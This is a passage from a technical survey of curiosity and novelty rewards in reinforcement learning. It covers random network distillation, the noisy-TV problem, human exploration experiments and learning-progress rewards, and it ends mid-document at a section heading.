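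A slow target also has drawbacks. The designer has to store a second network and choose how fast it follows the first. The scale of the reward drifts, so Guo and colleagues divide the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation. Collapse remains possible in principle, because Grill and colleagues acknowledge that collapsed features are still an equilibrium of their method, though they never saw training end there. Guo and colleagues claim success only in fairly deterministic environments.

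### Twenty-four rewards on three kinds of features

In their comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards, Keller and colleagues also varied the features by using three versions of the Dreamer world model. DreamerV3 reconstructs each observation from its internal state, NE-Dreamer predicts the features of the next observation, and R2-Dreamer matches its internal state to the features of the current one. The last two use a different method to prevent collapse, a loss that requires each predicted feature to correlate with its own target and not with the targets of other features. A constant feature correlates with nothing, so it incurs the full penalty.

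Every reward module took the world model's internal state as input, either using it directly or building its own features on top. After exploring without a task, each agent kept its world model and stored experience, received a new policy and practised a task. The baseline was an agent that practised for just as long from scratch. The gains below are percentages of a fully trained agent's score, averaged over nine combinations of task, observation type and world model.

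| Reward | Features used in the reward | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction error | the world model's own | +17.7% |
| ICM | added inverse-dynamics features | +12.8% |
| C-TeC | added contrastive features | +0.8% |
| Random network distillation | added frozen random network | +20.1% |
| Never Give Up | added inverse-dynamics features and frozen random network | +23.8% |
| Proto-RL | added features that learn to sort states into groups | +25.8% |
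| APT variant | added features that learn to increase the novelty reward | −1.7% |

Plain prediction error in the world model's own features did better than ICM, so an extra feature network did not help there. Proto-RL, which rewards novelty instead of surprise, did best with features of its own. The method whose features learned to make the reward larger had the worst result in the table. Like collapse, which shrinks the reward, this changes the reward without the agent learning anything about the world. The methods also differ in other ways, so Keller and colleagues caution against attributing the results to any one difference.

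Random network distillation did well even though its reward wasn't stable in Burda and colleagues' sense. The random network was frozen, but its input came from a world model that was still learning, so its output for the same observation could change. Evidently, an unstable reward can still lead an agent to useful experience.

The largest gain came in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting. An agent that had explored for 5 million steps with the Never Give Up reward on DreamerV3 scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of task practice. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice, and would have needed about 3.1 million steps, or 6.2 times as many, to catch up. Counting exploration, however, the curious agent used more experience in total, so exploring first is worthwhile only if the same world model serves several tasks or if task practice is harder to obtain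 than exploration.

Too much training inside a frozen world model can also hurt later learning. Keller and colleagues trained the new policies inside the frozen model before they practised in the real game. In Craftax, extending this training from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the policy's first attempts at the real game but made it worse at learning from real practice afterwards. With 500,000 updates, the first attempts stopped improving and later learning suffered much more. The researchers suggest that the model simulates familiar situations well but poorly represents the steps needed for further progress, so the policy becomes committed to what the model already covers. In a simulated walking task with camera images, more training inside the model helped throughout.

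No single combination of reward and features was best in every setting. In Craftax, before any practice, curiosity and novelty rewards did best with DreamerV3, while rewards for influence and skills did better with the other two world models. For the walking body with joint sensors, R2-Dreamer gave the best results after practice. The researchers also ranked all 24 rewards within each setting on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged the ranks of each family's top four. Curiosity averaged 83, novelty 65, and influence and skills 53. This comparison somewhat favors curiosity over novelty, because curiosity's top four were chosen from nine rewards, while novelty had only four.

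Keller and colleagues conclude that designers should develop the reward and the representation together. Their results support choosing and testing the two as a pair. The results don't show that a single loss should train both, as it does in BYOL-Explore, because none of the 24 reward modules could train the world model directly and BYOL-Explore wasn't among them.

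## Random network distillation

Freezing the feature network keeps the prediction target fixed, but a forward model must still predict events that may be random. Random network distillation (RND) keeps the frozen random network and drops the forward model. The agent instead predicts the frozen network's output for the observation it has just received. Burda and colleagues introduced the method in October 2018, two months after their large-scale study of curiosity.

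The frozen network's output depends only on the observation, so randomness in the game can't make it unpredictable. If the predictor is also large enough to imitate the frozen network, the method removes two of the four causes of prediction error listed earlier, randomness and an inadequate model.

### Computing the reward

In machine learning, distillation means training one network to imitate another. RND uses two networks with separate random starting weights:

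1. The target network f turns an observation x into a vector, f(x). Its weights never change.
2. The predictor network f̂ turns the same observation into a vector of the same length.
3. The intrinsic reward for reaching x is the squared distance between the two vectors: i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².
4. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce this distance on the observations the agent has collected.

In pseudocode:

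```
f     = random network, never trained
f_hat = second random network
play at random for a while to estimate each pixel's mean and sd

repeat:
    play 128 steps in each copy of the game
    for each new observation x:
        z = clip((x - mean) / sd, -5, 5)
        i = ||f_hat(z) - f(z)||^2
    divide each i by the running sd of the intrinsic returns
    update mean and sd from the new observations
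    update policy to raise 2 * extrinsic return + intrinsic return
    update f_hat to lower ||f_hat(z) - f(z)||^2
```

The line that computes z is essential because it normalises each pixel. Suppose a pixel has an average brightness of 100 out of 255 and a standard deviation of 2. If its brightness rises to 106, dividing by 255 gives a change of 0.024, while subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a change of 3. A trained network could learn larger weights to pick up the smaller change, but the target network's weights are frozen. Burda and colleagues warn that without normalisation, the target's output may hardly vary between observations and so carry little information about them.

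Normalisation also means the target is not completely fixed. The mean and standard deviation change as the agent sees more of the game, so the frozen network can receive a different input for the same screen later in training.

### Why the error tracks novelty

For example, suppose an observation is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the target outputs 2x₁ + 3x₂. The predictor outputs ax₁ + bx₂, with a and b both starting at 0.

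| Observation | Reward at first | After many visits to (1, 0) | After many visits to (0, 1) as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 25 | 9 | 0 |

The predictor learns the correct value of a from visits to (1, 0), but learns nothing about b. The reward at (1, 0) vanishes, and the reward at (0, 1) stays the same. The reward at (1, 1) falls partway because (1, 1) resembles (1, 0).

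Burda and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros, which stood for familiar states, and one other digit, which stood for rarely visited ones. They varied the proportions but kept the total number of images constant. The predictor's error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased.

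In a simple grid world, RND's reward behaves much like a count bonus, because each square has a fixed target and the prediction error shrinks with repeated visits. *Curiosity-Critic* describes RND in this setting as a learned, soft visit count.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide, fully trained networks, the expected RND error is proportional to the variance of a deep ensemble. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and researchers use the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty. RND therefore gives a measure of reducible uncertainty without the need to train many networks. The proof doesn't cover real networks, which have finite width and learn features as they train. In a small test with ten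 training points, RND error and ensemble variance came closer together as the networks got wider.

### Could the predictor copy the target everywhere?

The last column of the table above illustrates an objection to the method. After the agent has visited only two observations, the predictor matches the target on every possible input, including (1, 1), which the agent has never seen. A sufficiently powerful training method might also make a large predictor network match its target everywhere, and the agent would then receive no reward, even if it had explored very little.

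Burda and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor could match the target on every input, since a copy of the target would, but they reply that ordinary gradient-based training didn't find such a predictor in their MNIST test. That test covers only one kind of training on one simple dataset. In a long run on a game, even an imperfect copy would cause trouble if it generalised well enough that new places gave little more reward than old ones.

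### Separate values for the two returns

An agent learning with PPO, the algorithm used here, also estimates the return it can expect from each state, called the state's value. Because a return is a sum of rewards, it splits exactly into an extrinsic part and an intrinsic part. Burda and colleagues gave the network two outputs, one to estimate each part, and added them:

V = V_E + V_I

The designer can treat the extrinsic and intrinsic returns differently. The extrinsic return stops at game over. If it didn't, the agent could collect a reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this forever. The intrinsic return continues into the next game, because what the agent learned in one game makes the same places less novel in the next.

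Suppose a jump has a 20% chance of leading to novelty worth 10, and otherwise ends the game. Staying in safe places is worth 3. If the intrinsic return stops at game over, the jump is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent stays safe. If the return continues past game over and exploration after losing is worth 2.5, the jump is worth 2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4, so the agent takes it.

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents found more rooms when their intrinsic return continued past game over than when it stopped there, both with and without access to the game score. With the score, average returns were about the same in both cases. Using two value estimates didn't help by itself, since a single estimate did slightly better when both returns stopped at game over.

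Separate estimates also allow separate discount factors for extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. Raising the extrinsic factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of an immediate one, and at 0.999 it counts for about 37%. Raising the intrinsic factor as well made the agent perform worse.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Most runs used 128 copies of the game and 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second. At each step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action ("sticky actions"), so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence.

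Without access to the game score, one agent found 21 rooms. Four of the five runs in the same setting reached a best return of 6,700 points. They didn't reach this score consistently, because picking up an object gives little intrinsic reward once it is familiar.

When agents were also rewarded for the game score, the best one often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. One run in a longer experiment visited all 24 rooms, finished the level once and reached 17,500 points. With 1,024 copies of the game, agents averaged 10,070 points. Burda and colleagues kept the predictor's batch size fixed when they added copies, because otherwise the predictor might have learned faster too, and the curiosity reward might have faded before the policy could use it.

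"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also tested RND on five other Atari games with sparse rewards and compared it with a forward-model version. In that version, the predictor network used the current observation and action to predict the random features of the next observation, and everything else stayed the same.

| Game | RND | PPO without a bonus | Forward model | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
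| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

RND beat the average human in three of the six games, but in one of them, Gravitar, PPO did so without any bonus. RND helped most clearly in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. An earlier agent with a pseudo-count bonus had scored higher in Private Eye, at 15,806, so RND wasn't the best exploration bonus for every game.

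### Dangerous objects and saved keys

Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept returning to things that could kill it. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations keep giving a high reward because they are hard to reach and survive, and so are rare in the agent's experience. The intrinsic return continues after death, which may contribute, since an agent that dies loses only future points and the time it takes to get back.

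The agent was much worse at planning far ahead. The first level has four keys and six locked doors. Each key can open any door but works only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To reach it, the agent has to leave two easier doors closed, although opening them would earn points immediately. The novelty reward gave it too little reason to save keys, and it found this strategy only rarely, by chance. The researchers conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not plans that coordinate decisions over a long time.

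### Where the game stands now

Among methods given no special knowledge of the game, the highest scores now come from one that uses RND error without training a policy to maximise it. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) ran groups of game copies with mostly random actions. Whenever some copies in a group died, the method restarted them from the surviving copy with the highest score, using RND error to break ties. Because points are rare, ties were common, so the error often determined where the search went next.

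After 400 million frames, the search had found routes that scored 98,249 points on average. The researchers then trained policies on these routes with Salimans and Chen's method, which starts near the end of a route and works backwards. The policies averaged 196,312 points with sticky actions, and the best run reached 263,111. Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore had reached 43,791. In Pitfall!, where RND had found no rewards, the new policies averaged 101,972.

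When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the uncertainty signal, exploration in Montezuma's Revenge failed. RND error was therefore informative enough to guide a much better search, which suggests that much of the original difficulty was in training a policy to follow a changing reward. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the search must be able to reset the game to any saved state, and a robot in the real world can't reset its surroundings that way.

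Agents that play a single copy of the game from start to finish are much further behind. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built an agent that learns reusable skills, such as moving right and going down ladders. It rewards the skills for changing slowly varying features of a learned representation. On Montezuma's Revenge, it beat the other agents they tested but did not beat the human reference score. On Pitfall!, it got no positive return. The skills change as the representation changes, and the researchers note that a behaviour that once earned points may no longer be available through the same skill.

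### Unequal bonuses

In the example above, the agent initially receives a reward of 4 at one place and 9 at another, although it has visited neither. The difference comes only from the random weights. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, call this "initial bonus inconsistency". They also describe a final inconsistency, in which the reward, after long training, no longer separates places the agent has visited often from those it has visited less often.

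DRND uses several frozen random networks. Each time the agent visits a state, it picks one of them at random to supply the predictor's target. The predictor can't match them all, so its best output after n visits is the average of the n targets it has received. This average tends to get closer to the true average of all the networks' outputs as n grows, so the agent can estimate n from the remaining difference. The reward combines that estimate with the squared distance between the predictor's output and the true average.

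Yang and colleagues compared RND and DRND on 100 random datasets using KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match. Before training, when all bonuses should be equal, the divergence from a uniform distribution was 0.038 for RND and 0.007 for DRND. After training, the divergence from the standard count bonus, 1/√n, was 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for DRND.

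Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, replaced the set of networks with a normal distribution. In their method, RDD, a frozen network gives the mean μ(x) for each observation, and each visit draws a fresh answer around that mean with variance σ². If the predictor learns the exact average of n answers, its expected squared distance from the mean is

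σ²/n

The bonus therefore decays predictably, but its 1/n rate is too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. DRND takes a square root to get 1/√n. A real predictor won't learn the exact average, so Fang and colleagues prove only that the bonus is at most σ²/n plus a term for how far the predictor is from its best possible output.

These are their average scores:

| Game | RND | DRND | RDD |
|---|---|---|---|
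| Montezuma's Revenge | 5,494 | 6,829 | 8,239 |
| Private Eye | 3,318 | 6,057 | 11,223 |
| Gravitar | 3,130 | 3,875 | 3,342 |

RDD did best in the first two games and DRND in the third. The RND baseline in the table scored well below the original RND, which had reached 8,152 in Montezuma's Revenge and 3,906 in Gravitar. RDD's score in Montezuma's Revenge is about the same as the original RND's in 2018, so the table is better evidence of how the methods compare under one training setup than of progress on the game.

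### A signal that vanishes

Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, found evidence that the predictor generalises too well. They collected 2,700 states from an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, trained the reward networks on the earlier states and measured the error on later ones. With RND, the error fell towards zero even for states the predictor hadn't trained on. The random target's outputs differed clearly between rooms but were very similar within a room, which made them easy to predict.

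Their remedy, SND, trains the target as well. One version, SND-V, trains the target to give the same vector for two altered copies of one screen and vectors a distance of 1 apart for two different screens. Two other versions use different training tasks. In the same test, all three continued to give much higher rewards for new states than for old ones. This difference matters because a target could also keep the error high by changing faster than the predictor can follow, which would raise the reward for familiar states too.

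The table gives the average of the highest scores reached in nine runs per method:

| Game | RND | SND-V | Best other SND version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 6,689 | 14,973 | 7,838 |
| Gravitar | 5,600 | 2,469 | 6,712 |
| Private Eye | 14,996 | 4,438 | 17,313 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SND-V more than doubled RND's score in Montezuma's Revenge, the game the researchers had used to choose their settings, but scored much lower than RND in Gravitar and Private Eye. The agents received a reward of 1 for each increase in score, whatever its size, so they weren't trying to maximise the score itself. In Montezuma's Revenge, the three SND versions did not differ significantly in the reward they received, and all averaged more than RND.

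Training the target also brings back the instability that freezing it had removed. In one version, the feature vectors began to grow exponentially, and Pecháč and colleagues had to add a penalty to limit the growth. In Pitfall!, moving creatures made the screens so varied that the predictor learned very slowly and the reward hardly fell.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) keeps the targets frozen but draws them from a distribution of random networks. It also regularises training so the networks can keep learning as the novelty signal changes. Both changes mattered for reliable exploration in its experiments.

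### Using the error as a penalty

The RND error can also serve as a penalty that keeps an agent close to familiar behavior. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't check whether an unfamiliar action works, so some methods subtract the RND error from its reward. The results depend heavily on the design of the frozen network. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023), only one of the designs tested let the policy bring the penalty down to the level of the recorded actions, while the penalty stayed much too high with the others.

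DRND's more even bonuses helped here as well. On a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, Yang and colleagues report an average score of 86.0 with a DRND penalty and 82.6 with an RND penalty. On a set of maze tasks, the averages were 76.0 with DRND and 60.9 with RND. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies an RND penalty to language models in systems that generate several answers and pick the highest-scoring one. The penalty is meant to keep the system from picking an answer that scores well only because it exploits flaws in the scoring.

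## The noisy-TV problem

Television static is random, so an agent watching it can't learn to predict the next frame. If the agent's reward is its prediction error, it can keep collecting reward just by watching. The noisy-TV problem is named after this thought experiment, and random network distillation (RND) was partly an attempt to avoid the problem.

### Errors that exploring can't reduce

Only one of the four causes of prediction error that Burda and colleagues listed, a lack of data, is a good reason to explore. The other three (randomness, an inadequate model and failed optimisation) can each keep an agent stuck in one place. In their large-scale study, they pointed out that a world without randomness causes the same trouble if the agent's model is too simple, learns badly or receives too little information. For example, a computer's random number generator follows a fixed rule, but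 an agent that can't work out the rule will find the output as unpredictable as static.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write each observation as a predictable part g plus noise ε that has nothing to do with how the environment works. If the noise averages zero and the model predicts f, the expected squared error is

E‖g + ε − f‖² = ‖g − f‖² + E‖ε‖²

Learning can reduce ‖g − f‖² to zero, but it can't change E‖ε‖². A reward for surprise includes both.

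### A coin and a room

Suppose an agent can watch someone flip a fair coin, with the result recorded as 0 or 1. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip, and any other prediction does worse on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of flips is worth at least

0.25 + 0.25 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.99² + … = 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 25

Next door is a room that the agent can learn to predict. Its error there is 1 on the first visit and halves on each later visit. Even without discounting, the room is worth at most

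1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

An agent that has to commit to either the room or the coin will stay with the coin. If it can switch freely, it will visit the room twice, for rewards of 1 and 0.5. A third visit would earn 0.25, the same as the coin, and later visits would earn less, so the agent leaves the room partly learned and doesn't return.

The problem gets worse the further ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor below about 0.86, the agent would care mostly about the next few steps, so the room would be worth more than the coin.

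Other unexplored rooms can draw the agent away from the coin, but only if they are close together. Each room gives a total reward of at most 2, so if reaching and exploring a room takes eight or more steps, the agent averages at most 0.25 per step. A well-designed game keeps supplying new scenes, which may be one reason Burda and colleagues didn't notice the problem in the games of their large-scale study.

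### Noise the agent can switch on

Hou and colleagues distinguish state noise, where the television is already on and the agent cannot influence it, from action-triggered noise, where the agent holds the remote control and its own actions produce the unpredictable pictures.

Inverse-dynamics features can filter out state noise, just as they filter out leaves moving in a breeze, because neither helps predict which action the agent took. This is how ICM coped with white noise in VizDoom.

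This filter fails when the agent has a remote control. If the picture has just changed, the agent probably pressed the button, so the picture now helps the inverse model infer the action. The feature network processes the images before and after the action separately, so it must give different channels different feature vectors to reveal the change. The forward model then has to predict which channel comes next, which it can't do.

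Suppose the button picks one of ten channels at random, and the features contain ten numbers, 1 for the current channel and 0 for the others. The forward model's best prediction is 0.1 for every number, which gives a squared error of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9 at every press, however long the model trains.

Hou and colleagues measured the effect in MountainCar, a simple simulated task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They gave the agent an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. An agent with inverse-dynamics features visited 90.9% of the possible combinations of position and speed without this control but only 12.8% with it, the largest relative drop among the seven methods tested. Some loss was unavoidable for every method because the car doesn't move while the noise is on, but another method lost only 12% of its coverage.

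They also compared the two kinds of noise in a 3D maze. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, a random photograph replaced the agent's view when it stood idle. The existing methods they tested explored less in the noisy versions, and explored least when the agent could trigger the noise.

### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in their August 2018 study, using a 3D maze of nine rooms built with the Unity game engine. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

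Agents trained on this reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. With an added curiosity reward, they typically learned to reach the goal every time, whether the forward model predicted inverse-dynamics features or frozen random features.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features. They don't quantify the delay, but they report that agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently if training ran long enough.

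The television therefore seriously distracted the agents but did not always trap them permanently. Unlike the agent in the coin example, these agents could also earn a reward at the goal, and an agent that still varies its actions may eventually reach it by chance. The agents that reached the goal despite the television still did better than agents with no curiosity.

The result also fits the explanation of why inverse-dynamics features fail. The television responded to the agent's actions, so inverse-dynamics training would favor features that represent it. Frozen random features have no mechanism for ignoring a television, whether or not it responds to the agent.

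### Randomness at a doorway

The noisy-TV problem can also occur in a game that has no noisy television. Burda and colleagues found that an agent using the forward-model version of RND, which had scored only 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

The randomness came from sticky actions, a setting that gives the game a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action. When the character stands close to a doorway, the agent can't know whether one more step will take the character into the next room.

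If two outcomes have probabilities p and 1 − p, and their feature vectors are a squared distance D apart, the smallest possible expected error is p(1 − p)D. With p = 0.25, this is about 0.19D. In the middle of a room, a repeated action moves the character by a few pixels, so D is small. At the doorway, it changes the whole screen, so D is large and the agent gets far more reward, even though the game is equally random in both places.

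Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!, although nobody had designed these games to contain a distraction and the predicted features were frozen. The problem can therefore arise in an ordinary environment, even with a stable feature network.

### Does random network distillation escape?

RND avoids the doorway trap because its target depends only on the screen the agent is already looking at, not on what comes next.

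But a television can also keep rewarding an RND agent by showing pictures it hasn't seen before. If the set has 30 channels, each with one fixed picture, the predictor will eventually learn all 30 and the reward will fade, even though the agent can never predict which channel comes next. If the set shows static, almost every frame is new, so the reward fades only if the predictor learns to match the frozen network on static in general. A predictor that generalised this well might also give too little reward for new places.

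*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested this on a 30-by-30 grid. Each square in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each square in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit, from more than 10⁶⁰ possible patterns. The agent started on the noisy side and explored for 35,000 steps while a world model learned to predict the pattern on each square.

The researchers ran RND in two ways, giving its two networks either the pattern on the screen or the agent's position on the grid. The table compares both versions with three other ways of exploring, with results averaged over five runs. The error is the world model's error on the learnable half, where guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give 7.07.

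| Reward | Time in learnable half, last 5,000 steps | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | about 0% | 7.11 |
| RND on the screen | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| RND on the position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Visit count | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| None (random walk) | 42.6% | 2.35 |

RND on the screen failed almost as badly as raw prediction error. Both agents ended up in the noisy half, even though 30% of their actions were random, and their world models learned almost nothing. RND on the position didn't get stuck there, because there are only 900 positions and the reward for each one fades with repeated visits. But it did only slightly better than a random walk, since a new position in the noisy half earned it as much reward as one in the learnable half.

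The random walk did well partly because nothing on the grid blocked its way. The visit-count agent's high error is harder to explain. The researchers attribute it to time wasted on noisy squares, but the agent with RND on the position wasted more time there and learned much better.

An agent that learns from a camera or a game screen is more like the agent that failed, because it receives no clean record of its position. Its designer would have to find features that leave out the noise, which is the problem ICM tried to solve.

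In Hou and colleagues' MountainCar test, an RND agent's coverage fell from 45.5% to 28.0% when the agent could trigger noise. The drop was much smaller than with inverse-dynamics features, though RND had explored less to begin with.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) used a maze of four rooms. In one room, an extra number in the observation changed at random at every step. An agent trained with RND and a reward for reaching the goal succeeded 90% of the time without this noise, and adding the noise lowered its success rate by about 11%. Even after finding the goal, it spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent that explored by seeking states resembling its goal.

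The noise in this maze was a single number between 0 and 11, so it could produce far fewer new observations than the noise on the grid. The agent was also rewarded for reaching a goal, and the researchers gave that reward twice the weight of the novelty reward. Both differences probably made the noise less damaging.

In another version of the maze, the agent controlled the extra number, which no longer changed at random. Raising or lowering it didn't help the agent reach the goal. The RND agent still visited 65% of the possible combinations of position and number, compared with 40% for the goal-seeking agent. Novelty rewards can therefore make an agent waste time on anything that has many variations, whether or not it is random.

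### Are people drawn to noise?

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a version of the noisy television for people. Participants moved between images by clicking one of three disks, looking for an image with a cash prize of 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. They had to find a prize five times. Along the way, one click led into a set of 50 images with no prizes. There, two of the disks took participants to another of the 50 images at random, and the third always led back out.

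The researchers analysed data from 57 participants. While looking for their first prize, they learned to avoid dead ends but spent more and more time among the random images. Each participant then kept finding the same prize, although all of them knew that the other two existed. Those who had found only the 2-franc prize searched longest, and for as long in the last round as in the second. Some of those who had found the 4-franc prize also went back to the random images, although there was nothing better to find.

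They weren't simply lost, since 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole path to the prize afterwards. But people with a smaller prize had a good reason to keep looking, and they couldn't be sure that the random images led nowhere. The clearest evidence of attraction to randomness therefore comes from the 4-franc group, which had only 17 people.

Modirshanechi and colleagues also fitted learning agents with different intrinsic rewards to the participants' choices. Agents rewarded for novelty fitted better than those rewarded for surprise or information gain, and by the fifth round they predicted over 60% of clicks, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers caution that their model, which has about 30 parameters, summarises behaviour and may not describe how people decide. They also note that their task resembled switching channels or scrolling through social media more than staring at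 static. An earlier human experiment, *Novelty is not surprise*, also found that novelty explained exploration better than surprise or uncertainty.

People may behave differently when their aim is to learn. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people guessed which foods cartoon monsters liked. Three families of monsters had preferences that followed rules of increasing difficulty, and a fourth family's preferences were random. After some practice with each family, participants spent 250 trials choosing which family to work on.

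The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible and to expect a test. This group spent 36.9% of its trials on the random family, well above the 25% expected from choosing evenly. The other group, which could choose freely and had no test, spent 23.4% of its trials on the random family, close to an even share, and preferred the easiest family.

So the people who were trying hardest to learn spent the most time on something they couldn't learn. An agent rewarded for its errors would behave similarly, but the people may have been taking a reasonable risk, because frequent mistakes can also mean that a rule is hard to find. Ten and colleagues found that people's choices depended partly on how often they were right and partly on whether they were improving. Sensitivity to improvement tends to steer a learner away from noise, and one of the main remedies for artificial agents is based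 on it.

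## Rewarding learning progress and information gain

An agent can avoid the noisy-TV problem if it earns reward only for the part of its prediction error that learning removes. Researchers estimate this part mainly by comparing a model's errors before and after training, measuring how much several models disagree, or measuring how far new data change the agent's beliefs about how its world works.

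Suppose an agent gives a fair coin a 0.9 chance of landing heads. Its squared error is 0.01 for heads and 0.81 for tails, so it averages 0.41. Once the agent has learned to forecast 0.5, the average is 0.25, which no forecast can beat. Learning has reduced the average error by 0.16, and the rewards for learning progress add up to the same amount. The agent earns 0.12 for moving its forecast from 0.9 to 0.7, another 0.03 for moving it to 0.6, and the last 0.01 for moving it to 0.5. After that it earns nothing from the coin, whereas a surprise reward would continue at 0.25 per flip.

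### Comparing errors before and after training

*Curiosity-Critic* gives a simple one-step version of Schmidhuber's 1991 reward for improvement:

i = e(before) − e(after)

The two terms are the model's error on a transition before and after one training step on it. This reward takes little compute because the agent needs only one model and one extra prediction.

It is also unreliable, because the agent sees single flips rather than averages. Suppose the forecast is already 0.5, and each training step moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest result. If the coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 0.55 and the squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. Tails lowers the forecast to 0.45 and reduces the error by the same amount. Either way the agent receives a reward of 0.0475, although its forecast has got worse. In this simple model, one-step progress is always 19% of the raw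 squared error, so it is a scaled-down surprise reward. The relationship is less exact for a neural network, but training on a random outcome still tends to reduce the error on that outcome.

The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues compared averages instead:

i = mean error over older experiences − mean error over recent, similar ones

Averaging reduces the noise. If the forecast improves from 0.9 to 0.7, the expected progress is 0.12, but the difference between two single errors has a standard deviation of about 0.45. With averages over 100 flips each, the standard deviation falls to about 0.045. However, averaging delays the reward, and the agent needs a way to decide which experiences are similar. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) noted that researchers had shown such methods working only with small inputs, and that the methods were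 hard to scale up to images.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues developed a version for images, called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses a second network, the error model, to estimate how badly the previous version of the forward model would have done:

1. The forward model predicts the next observation, and the agent calculates the logarithm of the mean squared error.
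2. The agent stores this value with the observation and action that led to it.
3. At regular intervals, the forward model trains on past transitions and the error model trains on the stored errors, which come from before the update.
4. The reward is the error model's estimate minus the current log error.

The reward is i = g(o, a) − log MSE, where g is the error model. Because of the logarithm, halving the error gives a reward of about 0.69 whether the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.004 to 0.002. The error model averages over similar transitions, so one lucky or unlucky outcome matters less.

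Hou and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include independent Gaussian noise, an idealised version of this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. The theorem only sets a minimum for the reward, so a larger reward doesn't guarantee more information, although they call the relationship monotone.

The first test of the LPM reward used handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both transitions reached zero after about 150 steps. AMA, a method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, needed about 400 steps and gave the two transitions different rewards before then. A third method, EDT, rewards states that seem far in time from those seen earlier in the episode, and it continued to give the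 random transition a higher reward.

In the 3D maze with random pixels or photographs, LPM visited an average of 1,348 of 2,176 possible states across the noise-free and noisy versions, 7.6% more than the next best method. EDT did slightly better in the version without noise. The MountainCar results show a similar trade-off:

| Reward | States covered without noise | With noise the agent can trigger |
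|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but two of these methods explored more than LPM when there was no noise. LPM's lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because each figure averages five runs and LPM's results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

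On Atari, where choosing to stand still could replace the screen with a random photograph, LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. The noise lowered its Space Invaders score by 3.9%, while the method that had scored best there without noise fell to zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM started earning points within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation (RND).

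### Subtracting the error that will remain

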